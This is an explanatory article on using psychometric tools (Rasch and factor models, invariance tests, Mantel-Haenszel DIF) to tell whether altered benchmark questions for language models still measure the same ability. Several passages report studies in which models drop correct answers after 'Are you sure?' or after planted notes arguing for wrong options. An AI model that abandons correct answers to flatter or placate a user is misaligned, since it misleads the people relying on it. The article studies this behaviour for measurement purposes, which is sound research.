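# Testing whether perturbed benchmark items still measure the same construct

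## Why a lower score on an altered question is ambiguous

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, and they also alter the questions to test how much a model's answers depend on details that shouldn't matter. They may reword a question, add an irrelevant sentence, or put conversation before or after it, while keeping the correct answer the same. Such a change is called a perturbation, and a conversational perturbation adds turns or spreads the question over several turns. When the average score falls, researchers often conclude that the models are unstable. Psychometricians, who study how tests measure abilities and traits, have long dealt with a related problem in human exams, where two versions of a question can look equivalent but measure different things.

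Suppose a researcher asks a model for the average speed of a car that covers 150 kilometres in 2.5 hours. The model correctly answers 60 kilometres per hour. The researcher then asks "Are you sure?", and the model apologises and answers 75. The correct answer is still 60, so the model earns a point for its first reply and none for its second.

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, ran this experiment on 2,985 multiple-choice word problems from the MathQA dataset, repeating "Are you sure?" over nine further turns. GPT-4.1-nano fell from 31.6% correct to 26.8% at its worst turn, and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 41.4% to 36.4%. Both are older models, and because their scores fluctuated between turns, picking the worst turn exaggerates the decline. In a control run, Gemini 1.5 Flash received 500 of the questions repeatedly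 without the challenge, and its accuracy moved by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the challenge itself probably accounts for much of the drop. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had reported a larger effect, with "Are you sure?" lowering the accuracy of Claude 1.3 by 27% on average over six datasets.

The direction of a score change can depend on the starting score, which makes it less informative. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points under the same follow-ups, which He and colleagues suspect was due to random switching. A model that switches at random among five options drifts towards 20% correct, so switching lowers a score that starts above 20% and raises one that starts below it.

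### Five explanations

The simplest explanation for a lower score is that the same model can give different results on the same input. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this "prediction noise" and separates it from the noise that comes from sampling one set of questions rather than another. When two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger than the sampling noise. Setting the temperature (the control for randomness in a model's output) to zero does not reliably remove it. According to earlier work reviewed in *MARO* (2026), outputs still vary under settings meant to be deterministic, and the variation can change model rankings.

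Noise of this kind should not by itself lower an average over many questions, but it can if a researcher selects questions by their first result. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, independently each time. If a researcher keeps the roughly 70 questions it answered correctly and asks them again unaltered, the model will get about 21 of them wrong.

A model is context-sensitive if its success rate changes systematically with the context even when the correct answer stays the same. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) took 300 questions that the model Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven screening attempts and added a note arguing for a specific wrong option. The error rate rose from 1% to 67% when the note came before the question, and was 40% when the same note came after the answer options. Noise is unlikely to explain such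 a large effect on questions the model almost never misses. However, Ni studied only one model, and cites other work in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

The altered question may also be harder while still measuring the same construct, the ability or disposition it is supposed to measure. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment in which 38 models worked on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red-herring passage. The passage cut the share of correct answers from 0.622 to 0.491. Human students would probably lose marks to such a passage too, and an examiner would be more inclined to call the question harder than to call the students unstable. The result could equally be described as context sensitivity, and we can't tell from the drop in the average which description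 is better.

A fourth possibility is that the altered question draws on another trait. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a version of Google's Gemma 3 answered 99.0% of a set of factual questions correctly with no prior context, 95.0% after conversations on unrelated themes, and 11.8% after an "opposite day" context. A model that follows the rules of that game gives false answers because the game calls for them, so its score against the ordinary answer key mostly reflects whether it follows those rules. Asking "Are you sure?" could have a milder form of this effect. It can be a request to check the arithmetic or a polite hint that the answer is wrong, so the score on the second reply may reflect both arithmetic ability and a tendency to stand by an answer.

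Last, the lower score may come from the scoring method. If the model replies "Yes, I am" and the scoring program searches for an option letter, the program may mark a correct answer wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from scoring artefacts by giving models the same questions under 12 prompt templates. Gemma-2's accuracy on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28, under a rigid method that compares the probabilities of the answer options. When a second language model judged whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The average rank correlation between templates, across four open models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

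That does not rule out the other explanations. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of the answers, and for 27% of the questions the verdict was not the same under all 12 templates. The average can therefore stay nearly constant while the verdicts on a fair number of individual questions change.

### What depends on the explanation

Each explanation for a lower score calls for a different remedy. Averaging over several runs reduces noise, and a better parser removes a scoring artefact. If the altered questions are harder, the developer needs a more capable model, and training the existing one to ignore follow-ups would not fix the problem. If the questions draw on a second trait, such as the model's tendency to stick to its answer, the developer has to decide how much of that trait is desirable, since a model that never changes its answer can't accept a correction.

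Ni measured this trade-off and found that showing the model its own earlier worked solution before a note suggesting an answer protected both correct and wrong answers from change. When the first answer was correct, this step removed most of the effect of a bare wrong claim and about half the effect of a wrong claim with an argument. When the first answer was wrong and a bare note named the right option, the share of successful corrections fell from 80% to 23%.

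Flawed items can also reorder a ranking, which matters to someone choosing between models. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, contain errors. In one case the scoring accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". After the faulty items were removed, they report, DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second of eleven models. Its score went from 80.9% to 94.6%, but deleting 8.8% of the items could raise it to 88.7% at most, even if the model had missed every one of them, so something else must also have changed. A rise to 88.7% would still have moved the model up about two places.

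### Items, constructs and the response matrix

An item is one benchmark question together with its scoring rule. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the example of continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, where 21 is correct and any other answer is an error. The construct that such items measure might be reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Researchers infer it from the answers.

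That inference is based on the response matrix, which Truong and Koyejo (2025) define in their textbook *AI Measurement Science* as a table with one row per model and one column per item. Each cell records how the model did, often as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A perturbation study needs a separate entry for each condition, and for each run if there are several. Averages discard much of this detail. Suppose a model scores 1, 1, 1, 0 on four items in their original form and 1, 0, 0, 1 after the perturbation. Accuracy drops from 75% to 50%, a net loss of one item, but two of the three originally correct items became wrong (a degradation rate of 67%), and three of the four items changed in either direction (a flip rate of 75%).

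Item response theory is a family of statistical models that turn such a matrix into positions on a common scale, and *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes it as widely used for language-model benchmarks that take difficulty into account. The simplest member, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each language model an ability and each item a difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

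When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. With ability 1 and difficulty 0, the chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. In this example the odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 1, the difference between ability and difficulty.

Suppose that asking "Are you sure?" lowers this chance from 0.73 to 0.50. The formula fits the drop equally well if the item's difficulty rose from 0 to 1 or if the model's ability fell from 1 to 0, because it depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If every item shifts by the same amount, more data of the same kind cannot separate the two explanations. To separate them, the researcher has to assume that some items did not change and use those as anchors for the scale.

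The two-parameter model adds a discrimination for each item, which governs how sharply it separates weaker from stronger models:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

With ability 1, difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, the chance is about 0.88. If a perturbation leaves the difficulty alone and reduces the discrimination to 0.5, the chance falls to 0.62. For a weaker model with ability −1, the same change raises it from 0.12 to 0.38. A pattern like that is a warning that the item no longer tracks the ability as it did, perhaps because success now depends partly on something else. (Multiple-choice tests often call for a third parameter, a floor for lucky guesses.)

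### An unchanged answer does not mean an unchanged item

The answer key determines which reply counts as correct, but not how hard that reply is to reach or which abilities it takes. If the car's journey lasts 150 minutes instead of 2.5 hours, the answer is still 60 kilometres per hour, but the solver has to convert units first, which makes the question a little harder, though it arguably still measures the same arithmetic. If the question is in Finnish, the answer is also 60, but the question now tests Finnish as well. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines translated benchmarks for this reason, looking for differential item functioning, where equally able test-takers have different chances of answering the same item correctly. If the user has just said that every answer today should be false, 60 is no longer the appropriate reply.

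A perturbation study requires measurement invariance, which means that models with the same level of the construct have the same chance of giving each response to the original item as to the altered one. Whether this holds is an empirical question that cannot be settled by reading the two versions side by side.

Two older ideas from testing help to place the problem. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. In the classical theory that Truong and Koyejo present, it is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from stable differences between test-takers:

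reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Construct validity is the degree to which the scores support claims about the construct. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms for everybody is consistent but useless for weighing people. The same textbook lists sensitivity to prompt format both as a source of noise that reduces reliability and as a systematic influence that threatens validity. Both listings are defensible. Format acts as noise if the evaluator draws formats at random and averages over them. If everyone uses a single format that happens to suit some models, it causes a bias that adding more items will not average out.

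Philosophers of measurement disagree about what makes a test valid. Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that the construct exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl instead define a construct by its place in a network of relations to other constructs and observations. Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Under the network account, a researcher can check whether altered questions keep the relations to other measures that the originals had, without first settling what goes on inside the model.

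Few benchmark developers have done this groundwork even for unaltered questions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the benchmark articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Some evidence of construct validity was included in 53.4% of the articles, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52, where 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

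Two of the review's recommendations can conflict when developers alter questions. Bean and colleagues advise developers to include variations of their questions, because models are known to react to small changes in wording. They also advise them to measure only the intended phenomenon, and warn that demands such as a strict output format, which 21.1% of the benchmarks impose, can test a separate ability. A developer who adds variations therefore has to check that each one still measures only the intended phenomenon.

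## Testing invariance with multi-group factor analysis

Psychometricians check whether two versions of a test measure the same thing by fitting a statistical model to the answers from each version and comparing the parameters. The definition of measurement invariance behind this check comes from Gideon Mellenbergh and William Meredith. In the notation of Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, invariance holds when, for every item and every group,

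P(response | factor, group) = P(response | factor)

The factor is the test-taker's position on the construct, and the vertical bar means "given". If we know the factor, also knowing the group does not help us predict the response. In a perturbation study, the "group" is the condition, original or altered.

This definition allows average scores to differ. In *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) point out that invariance makes scores comparable but not necessarily equal. If an added conversation lowers the models' ability, their scores will fall, but invariance can still hold.

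The most popular way to test the definition is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which Karl Jöreskog introduced in 1971. "Confirmatory" means that the researcher specifies beforehand which items depend on which factor. For each item, the model is

score = intercept + loading × factor + residual

The intercept is the expected score of a test-taker whose factor is zero. The loading is the rise in the expected score for each extra unit of the factor, and the residual covers everything else that moves the score, including chance. Intercepts and loadings correspond to difficulty and discrimination in item response theory. Nobody observes the factor directly, so the software estimates the parameters from the averages and covariances of the scores, which the model ties together:

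mean score = intercept + loading × factor mean

covariance of two items = first loading × second loading × factor variance

### The four tests

The tests run from loose to strict, and each keeps the equality constraints of the one before it. The first, the configural test, requires only that the same items depend on the same factors in both conditions; the parameter values may differ. If the test fails, the items group differently in the two conditions. For example, a user's challenge might split a one-factor arithmetic test into two factors, one of them for questions with a tempting wrong answer. Passing the configural test is not enough to justify comparing scores between conditions.

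The metric test holds the loadings equal across the two conditions. If it fails, at least one item tracks the factor more closely in one condition than in the other. A lower loading after the perturbation means that strong models have lost part of their lead on that item. If the test passes, the researcher can compare how the factor covaries with other variables, but not its averages. For example, the researcher can check whether arithmetic ability goes with coding ability to the same extent in both conditions.

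The researcher can compare factor means, and so estimate how far the ability itself fell, only if the scalar test passes. This test holds the intercepts equal as well as the loadings. When it fails, models with the same ability score systematically higher or lower on an item in one of the conditions. The item may have become harder, or the scoring program may treat the new replies differently.

The strict test adds equal residual variances. A failure means that answers scatter more widely around their expected values in one condition. Methodologists disagree about whether this test is needed. Leitgöb and colleagues see no direct consequences for comparing factor means and note that most applied researchers skip it. Wu, Li and Zumbo treat strict invariance as a necessary condition for comparing constructs. There is a good argument for the stricter view when benchmark items are scored right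 or wrong, as the section on thresholds below explains.

Full invariance is rare in survey data. A researcher who finds a few unequal parameters can let those differ between groups and compare the factor means through the remaining items, an approach called partial invariance. Some methodologists say that two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough. A few studies found this too lenient, although simulations by Pokropek and colleagues in 2019 supported it under various conditions. Either way, the researcher has to choose the right items to treat as unchanged.

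### How much worse a fit is acceptable

Adding equality constraints to a model can never improve its fit, so researchers test how much worse the fit becomes, traditionally with the chi-square difference test. Suppose a benchmark has ten clusters of items that depend on one factor. Holding the loadings equal across two versions adds nine constraints, because one loading is already used to set the scale. If the loadings are truly equal, chi-square, which measures misfit, will rise by more than 16.9 only about one time in twenty. A rise of 12 would therefore pass the test, and a rise of 30 would fail.

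This test depends heavily on sample size. With thousands of test-takers it rejects invariance over trivial differences, and with a few dozen language models it could miss large ones. Many researchers therefore look at the comparative fit index (CFI), which rates a model against a baseline in which all items are unrelated and has a maximum of 1. By convention, they accept the added equalities if the CFI drops by no more than about 0.01, though other cut-offs are in use. *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores*, which examines a risk assessment for men on parole, applies a CFI cut-off of 0.002 to the scalar test because the items have ordered categories.

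The choice of criterion may affect whether a study finds invariance. In *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, Putnick and Bornstein (2016) surveyed published invariance tests and found that studies reporting indices such as the CFI also tended to report higher levels of invariance. These indices may be more lenient, or researchers may prefer to report the index that gives the better result. In *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, Hayduk (2016) argues that researchers often don't test the configural model properly, and that if this model is wrong, the later comparisons only show that a wrong model fits both groups about equally well.

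### Thresholds for right and wrong answers

The linear formula works reasonably well for a score such as the share of correct answers in a cluster of forty items. For a single item scored 1 or 0 it can predict impossible values, such as an expected score of 1.1 for a very able model. Psychometricians therefore apply the formula to an unobserved continuous response and assume that the answer is correct when this response exceeds a threshold. They usually set the intercept to zero, and the threshold takes its place as the measure of how hard the item is. With normally distributed residuals,

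P(correct) = Φ((loading × factor − threshold) / residual standard deviation)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Doubling the loading, the threshold and the residual standard deviation together leaves this probability unchanged, so right/wrong data cannot determine all three. The metric model therefore cannot be distinguished from the configural one, so researchers test loadings and thresholds together. Tse and colleagues show that factor means are also comparable only if at least some of the items pass the strict test. With three or more ordered response categories, passing the scalar test is enough.

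A change in residual variance can change the chance of a correct answer even when the model's ability and the item's threshold stay the same. If a model has a factor score of 0 and an item has a threshold of −0.5 and a residual standard deviation of 1, the chance of a correct answer is Φ(0.5), or 0.69. If a perturbation doubles only the residual standard deviation, the chance falls to Φ(0.25), or 0.60. On a harder item with a threshold of 0.5, the same change raises the chance from 0.31 to 0.40. Noise that is equal in both versions has no such effect, but extra noise in one version pulls the chance of a correct answer on every item towards one half, much as random switching of answers pulls multiple-choice scores towards the guessing rate.

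Tse and colleagues simulated two groups with the same factor mean but gave one group a larger residual variance on some items. In the worst case, with three of ten items affected and a variance 2.25 times as large, comparing average scores on right/wrong items produced a false difference in 18.16% of trials instead of the intended 5%. An ordinary perturbation study also compares average scores, so its main result, the drop in accuracy, requires the strictest of the four conditions to hold for every item. Psychologists often overlook this requirement too. Of 31 articles from 2017 and 2018 that tested invariance with categorical items, 58% stopped before the strict test.

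### The same models answer both versions

In a perturbation study, the same language models usually answer both the original and the altered items, so the design is repeated-measures. The name "multi-group" suggests separate groups of people, such as Germans and Americans. For repeated measures, researchers often fit a single factor model to the whole sample, as *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* describes, with each test-taker's answers to both versions in one row. The original items have one factor and the altered items another, and the analyst estimates the correlation between the two.

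The analyst also lets the residuals of the two versions of each item correlate, because a model trained on the car question may do well on it with or without a follow-up, for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic. If the residual variance of a cluster's score is 0.01 in each condition and the two residuals correlate at 0.8, the variance of their difference is 0.01 + 0.01 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.004. Treating the conditions as independent groups would give 0.02, which is five times too high and could hide a real change. If the analyst uses the paired design but leaves out the residual correlations, the model fit will tend to attribute item-specific similarities to the factors, making the two factors look more alike than they are.

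*Psychometric refinement of the study-related perfectionism scale in Chinese adolescents* reports a small example of such a test, in which 133 students answered the same four items twice over seven weeks. Holding the loadings equal did not significantly worsen the fit (chi-square rose by 4.08 for 3 constraints), but holding all the thresholds equal did (37.15 for 16 constraints). The fit became acceptable again when the researchers required equal thresholds for only two items. They picked those items because they looked stable in the same data, which makes the acceptable fit less convincing than if they had named the items in advance. Under this partial model, the two factors correlated at 0.61, so the students' relative positions had changed a good deal.

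### An example with two clusters

Suppose a benchmark has a cluster A of multi-step word problems and a cluster B of one-step problems, and each model's score is its share of correct answers in the cluster. Both clusters have an intercept of 0.70. The loading is 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B. The factor has a mean of zero in the original condition, so the average model scores 0.70 on both clusters, and a model one unit above average scores 0.80 on A and 0.75 on B. (Two clusters keep the arithmetic short. A real analysis needs more, since a one-factor model of three scores will fit almost any data from a single condition.)

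The table gives the expected results of four changes. Its last column compares a model one unit above the average with a model one unit below it.

| Change | Mean on A | Mean on B | Stronger model's lead on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original items) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Factor falls by one unit | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intercept of A falls to 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Loading of A falls to 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
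| Intercepts fall to 0.60 (A) and 0.65 (B) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

When the factor falls by one unit, each cluster's average falls by its loading, which is 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B. If only A's intercept falls, by 0.10, then A's average falls by 0.10 and B's stays the same. A fall in the shared factor can't produce that pattern while the intercepts stay equal, so the scalar test fails. The test doesn't identify which cluster changed, because the same averages would appear if the factor had fallen by one unit and B had become easier by 0.05.

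The drop in A's loading shrinks the stronger model's lead on A from 0.20 to 0.04, so A now barely measures the ability. The metric test is designed to detect this change. A study that compared only averages would report no effect, because both averages are unchanged when the factor mean is zero. If the models averaged one unit above zero on the factor, A's mean would fall from 0.80 to 0.72.

In the last row the ability of the models is unchanged, and both clusters have become harder in proportion to their loadings. The results match those of a one-unit fall in the factor exactly. The algebra is short. If every intercept falls by c times its loading, then

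mean score = intercept − c × loading + loading × factor mean = intercept + loading × (factor mean − c)

which is the formula for a fall of c in the factor with the old intercepts. The same holds for each individual model's expected score, so a larger sample would help no more than it does with a uniform shift in the Rasch model. The scalar test passes, and the software reports that ability fell by one unit.

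Proportional drops could well occur. A perturbation that adds more of the same kind of work, such as a distracting figure that the solver has to work out is irrelevant, would plausibly lower scores most on the items that already depend most on reasoning.

### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Organisational psychologists met a similar problem in the 1970s, when they used questionnaires to test whether a training course had changed people. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change in 1976, and *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) quotes their definitions. Alpha change is a true change in level, measured with a constant scale. Beta change occurs when respondents recalibrate the scale, so that a "4" no longer means what it did before. Gamma change occurs when respondents redefine the concept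 itself.

A related term, response shift, comes from research on education. Howard and colleagues introduced it in 1979 after a course meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the course had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that the participants had changed their standard for what counts as dogmatic. Health researchers later took up the term. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10. After an attack of renal colic, the patient rates the same back pain at 3, because the worst pain they can imagine is now worse. The paper defines response shift as an effect that occurs when the change in the construct does not fully explain the observed change in scores.

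In 2005 Frans Oort matched the kinds of shift to the parameters of the factor model. A changed factor structure indicates redefinition of the construct, a changed loading indicates that the item has become more or less important to it, and a changed intercept indicates recalibration. He also split the change in an item's average into three parts, in a formula that Leitgöb and colleagues reproduce:

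change in mean = change in intercept + change in loading × new factor mean + old loading × change in factor mean

Suppose that in cluster A the intercept falls from 0.70 to 0.65, the loading from 0.10 to 0.02, and the factor mean from 0 to −1. The average drops by 0.07, from 0.70 to 0.63. The formula splits this into −0.05 from the intercept, +0.08 from the loading and −0.10 from the true change in the factor. The observed drop is smaller than the part due to ability because A also became less sensitive to ability. The calculation requires at least one other cluster whose parameters did not change, since otherwise the factor mean has no fixed scale.

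Researchers don't all match labels to parameters as the formula does. Schmitt's method counts unequal loadings as beta change, while Oort puts them in a separate category. Schmitt and colleagues compared three methods on 110 students who rated their instructor early in the term and again just before or just after the first exam. Two methods led to reasonably similar conclusions, and the third led to rather different ones.

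Researchers need some care when applying these ideas to language models. Vanier and colleagues restrict response shift to self-reports that involve a judgement, whereas benchmark responses are scored against an answer key. Beta change would then correspond to a harder item or a stricter scoring program. Vanier and colleagues also list effects of order and framing as rival explanations that a study of response shift should rule out, but researchers change order and framing on purpose in a conversational perturbation. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* notes that the factor-model method assumes that only a minority of items shift, but a researcher who adds "Are you sure?" to every question has no particular reason to expect that.

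### Equal parameters and the same construct

A passed scalar test may not show that both versions measure the same construct, although researchers often infer that they do. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that valid comparisons between populations require invariance, but that a construct may fail to carry over even when the item parameters look similar. Their concern is with giving human tests to language models, but a small extension of the example shows that their point also applies to two versions of a benchmark.

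Suppose that after "Are you sure?" a correct final answer depends on arithmetic and also on steadiness, the tendency to keep an answer under challenge. Suppose too that each cluster draws on steadiness in proportion to its arithmetic loading, and that steadiness has a mean of zero:

score = intercept + loading × (arithmetic + steadiness) + residual

The intercepts and loadings are unchanged. If the residual variances are also unchanged, the altered items pass all four tests, even though their factor is now the sum of two traits. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, argued that item bias probably depends on irrelevant traits of this kind. Here the tests find no bias despite such a trait, because its effect on each item is proportional to that of the intended ability.

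The repeated-measures design also estimates the correlation between the original and altered factors, which two separate groups of models would not provide. If arithmetic and steadiness are unrelated and vary equally, this correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the altered factor has twice the variance of the original. A correlation close to 1 is therefore better evidence for a common construct than equal parameters alone.

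Even when the correlation is low, the added term could represent either steadiness or a model-specific gain or loss of arithmetic ability under pressure, because the equation is the same in both cases. To choose between these interpretations, a researcher needs evidence from outside the test, such as whether the models whose arithmetic scores drop most under pressure also give in when a user disputes a plain fact that requires no calculation.

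A failed test also does not prove that the construct has changed. Vanier and colleagues regard a violation of invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a change of meaning. If the altered prompt happens to elicit "$7.00" and the scoring program rejects it because the key has "$7", the intercepts of the money questions will fall and the scalar test may fail, even though the models are doing the same arithmetic.

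## Detecting items that change, and the need for anchors

When a scalar test fails, psychometricians find the items responsible by checking each one for differential item functioning (DIF), in this case between the original and the altered condition.

The comparison has to be between test-takers of equal ability. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, separate DIF from impact, a difference in results that comes from ability. Without matching on ability, the comparison can even give the opposite result. Suppose one group of 100 models has 80 strong members, of which 70% answer an item correctly, and 20 weak ones, of which 30% do. The overall rate is 62%. A second group has 20 strong models, of which 80% answer correctly, and 80 weak ones, of which 40% do, so its overall rate is 48%. The item is easier for the second group at both levels of ability but looks harder for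 it overall. Michaelides (2008), in *An Illustration of a Mantel-Haenszel Procedure to Flag Misbehaving Common Items*, gives this reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, as a reason to match.

### The Mantel-Haenszel method

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the most widely used method in 1959, and Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer popularised it for testing in 1988. The analyst sorts test-takers into bands by total score, then compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer (the number right divided by the number wrong) within each band. The table gives invented counts for one item.

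| Ability band | Version | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | Original | 12 | 8 |
| Weaker models | Altered | 8 | 12 |
| Stronger models | Original | 18 | 2 |
| Stronger models | Altered | 15 | 5 |

In the weaker band, the odds are 12/8 = 1.5 for the original and 8/12 = 0.67 for the altered version, a ratio of 2.25. In the stronger band they are 9 and 3, a ratio of 3. The method combines the bands into a common odds ratio:

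common odds ratio = sum of (original right × altered wrong / band total) ÷ sum of (original wrong × altered right / band total)

= (12 × 12 / 40 + 18 × 5 / 40) ÷ (8 × 8 / 40 + 2 × 15 / 40) = 5.85 ÷ 2.35 ≈ 2.49

A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts the ratio to its "delta" scale of difficulty by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. This constant matches the denominator above only by coincidence. Here the result is −2.14, and the minus sign means the altered version is harder.

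ETS sorts items into three DIF categories. Category C, for large DIF, requires a size of at least 1.5 (an odds ratio of about 1.9) that is also significantly greater than 1. Category A is for items whose DIF is smaller than 1 or not significantly different from zero, and category B covers the rest. An effect of 2.14 is large enough for category C, but with only 80 answers its standard error is about 1.2, so it does not differ significantly from zero (p ≈ 0.08) and the item falls in category A. Ten times as many answers in the same proportions would reduce the standard error to about 0.39 and put the item in category C.

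The rule for category C often misses differential item functioning (DIF) even with large samples, according to *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012). Benchmark studies seldom have that many models, so an item in category A may well have changed.

A large overall effect causes a different problem. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applied the method to language models tested in several languages. The method gave no result for roughly 32% of item-language combinations because bands were sparse or empty. Nearly all items fell into category C under a worst-case classification, because ETS set its thresholds for much smaller effects. A conversation that lowers scores a lot could cause the same problem.

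### Paired answers and the matching score

The Mantel-Haenszel test assumes independent answers. In a perturbation study the 80 answers in the example would probably come from 40 models that each answered both versions, which breaks the assumption.

The counts also don't show how each model's result changed. The altered version has seven fewer correct answers, which could mean that seven models went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, or that fourteen went from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right. McNemar's test, which uses only the models whose result changed, gives a p-value of 0.016 in the first case and 0.19 in the second, whereas the Mantel-Haenszel test gives 0.08 in both.

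McNemar's test only shows that success on this item fell. To find out whether it fell more than on other items, the analyst has to model all the items together. Truong and Koyejo describe a suitable starting point for paired response matrices, the many-facet Rasch model, which they use for people who work with and without AI help. It adds an effect of the condition to the Rasch model. For detecting DIF, the analyst can add a separate shift for each item:

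log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty + condition effect + item shift

In a mixed model, the analyst also includes random terms for how the condition affects each model and for each model-item pair. The model-item term serves the same purpose as the correlated residuals in the factor model.

Every method needs a definition of "equal ability", and the perturbation may have affected the score that defines it. Suppose a follow-up lowers the log-odds of success by 0.8 on every item. If the analyst sorts the models by their scores on the original items, each model stays in the same band in both conditions, and every item looks harder by about 1.9 delta points (0.8 × 2.35). If the analyst sorts by the score in each condition, the models drop into lower bands after the follow-up, and the analyst compares them with models that were weaker to begin with. Under the Rasch model, all the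 DIF then disappears, even though both analyses use the same answers and are calculated correctly.

The matching score is slightly circular in any case, as Michaelides notes, because it includes the item under study. Holland and Thayer showed, however, that under the Rasch model the test behaves correctly only if that item stays in the score.

### Effects that depend on ability

DIF is uniform if the difference in log-odds between the groups is the same at every level of ability, and non-uniform if it varies. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) explains that the Mantel-Haenszel method is not designed to detect non-uniform DIF.

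The earlier item had difficulty 0, and its discrimination fell from 2 to 0.5. With 100 models at ability 1 and 100 at ability −1, the counts of right and wrong answers go from 88/12 to 62/38 in the stronger band and from 12/88 to 38/62 in the weaker one. The numerator and denominator of the common odds ratio then contain the same two terms in reverse order. The ratio is exactly 1, so the method finds no DIF even though the item has lost most of its power to separate models.

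Logistic regression handles both kinds. For each item the analyst fits

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × score + c × condition + d × score × condition

where the condition is 0 for the original and 1 for the altered version. The coefficient c measures uniform DIF and d measures non-uniform DIF. In the example, if the score equals ability, the log-odds are 2 × ability in the original and 0.5 × ability in the altered version, so c is 0 and d is −1.5. The score still has the weaknesses of any matching score, since it is only a stand-in for ability and may contain other changed items.

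### Difficulty shifts in item response models

Item response models replace the observed score with an estimated ability. The analyst estimates each item's difficulty in both conditions, puts the estimates on one scale, and tests whether an item's difficulty has shifted. To do this, the analyst can divide the shift by its standard error, or compare the fit of a model that holds difficulties equal across conditions with one that doesn't. A change in discrimination corresponds to non-uniform DIF.

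If the Rasch model holds, the approach agrees closely with Mantel-Haenszel, as Zwick (1989) discusses in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* In the example, the common odds ratio of 2.49 corresponds to a difficulty shift of about 0.91 logits. If items differ in discrimination, two models being tested can have the same number of correct answers but different estimated abilities, and Mantel-Haenszel can then flag items that have not changed.

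The number of models limits this approach too. With 40 models, the standard error of one item's difficulty is at least 0.32 logits under the Rasch model. If the analyst treats the two conditions as independent, a single item has to shift by about 0.9 logits to reach significance. A shift that large toward greater difficulty lowers a success rate from 50% to 29%.

### Why a uniform drop has two readings

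The Rasch model could not tell a fall in ability from a uniform rise in difficulty, and a line of algebra explains why. If we add the same constant c to every ability and every difficulty in the altered condition, then

(ability + c) − (difficulty + c) = ability − difficulty

so every probability stays the same. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of detection methods, give the general proof for groups whose average ability is free to differ. Adding a discrimination parameter doesn't help, because it multiplies the same difference. If discriminations may also change between conditions, the unit of the scale becomes arbitrary as well as its zero point.

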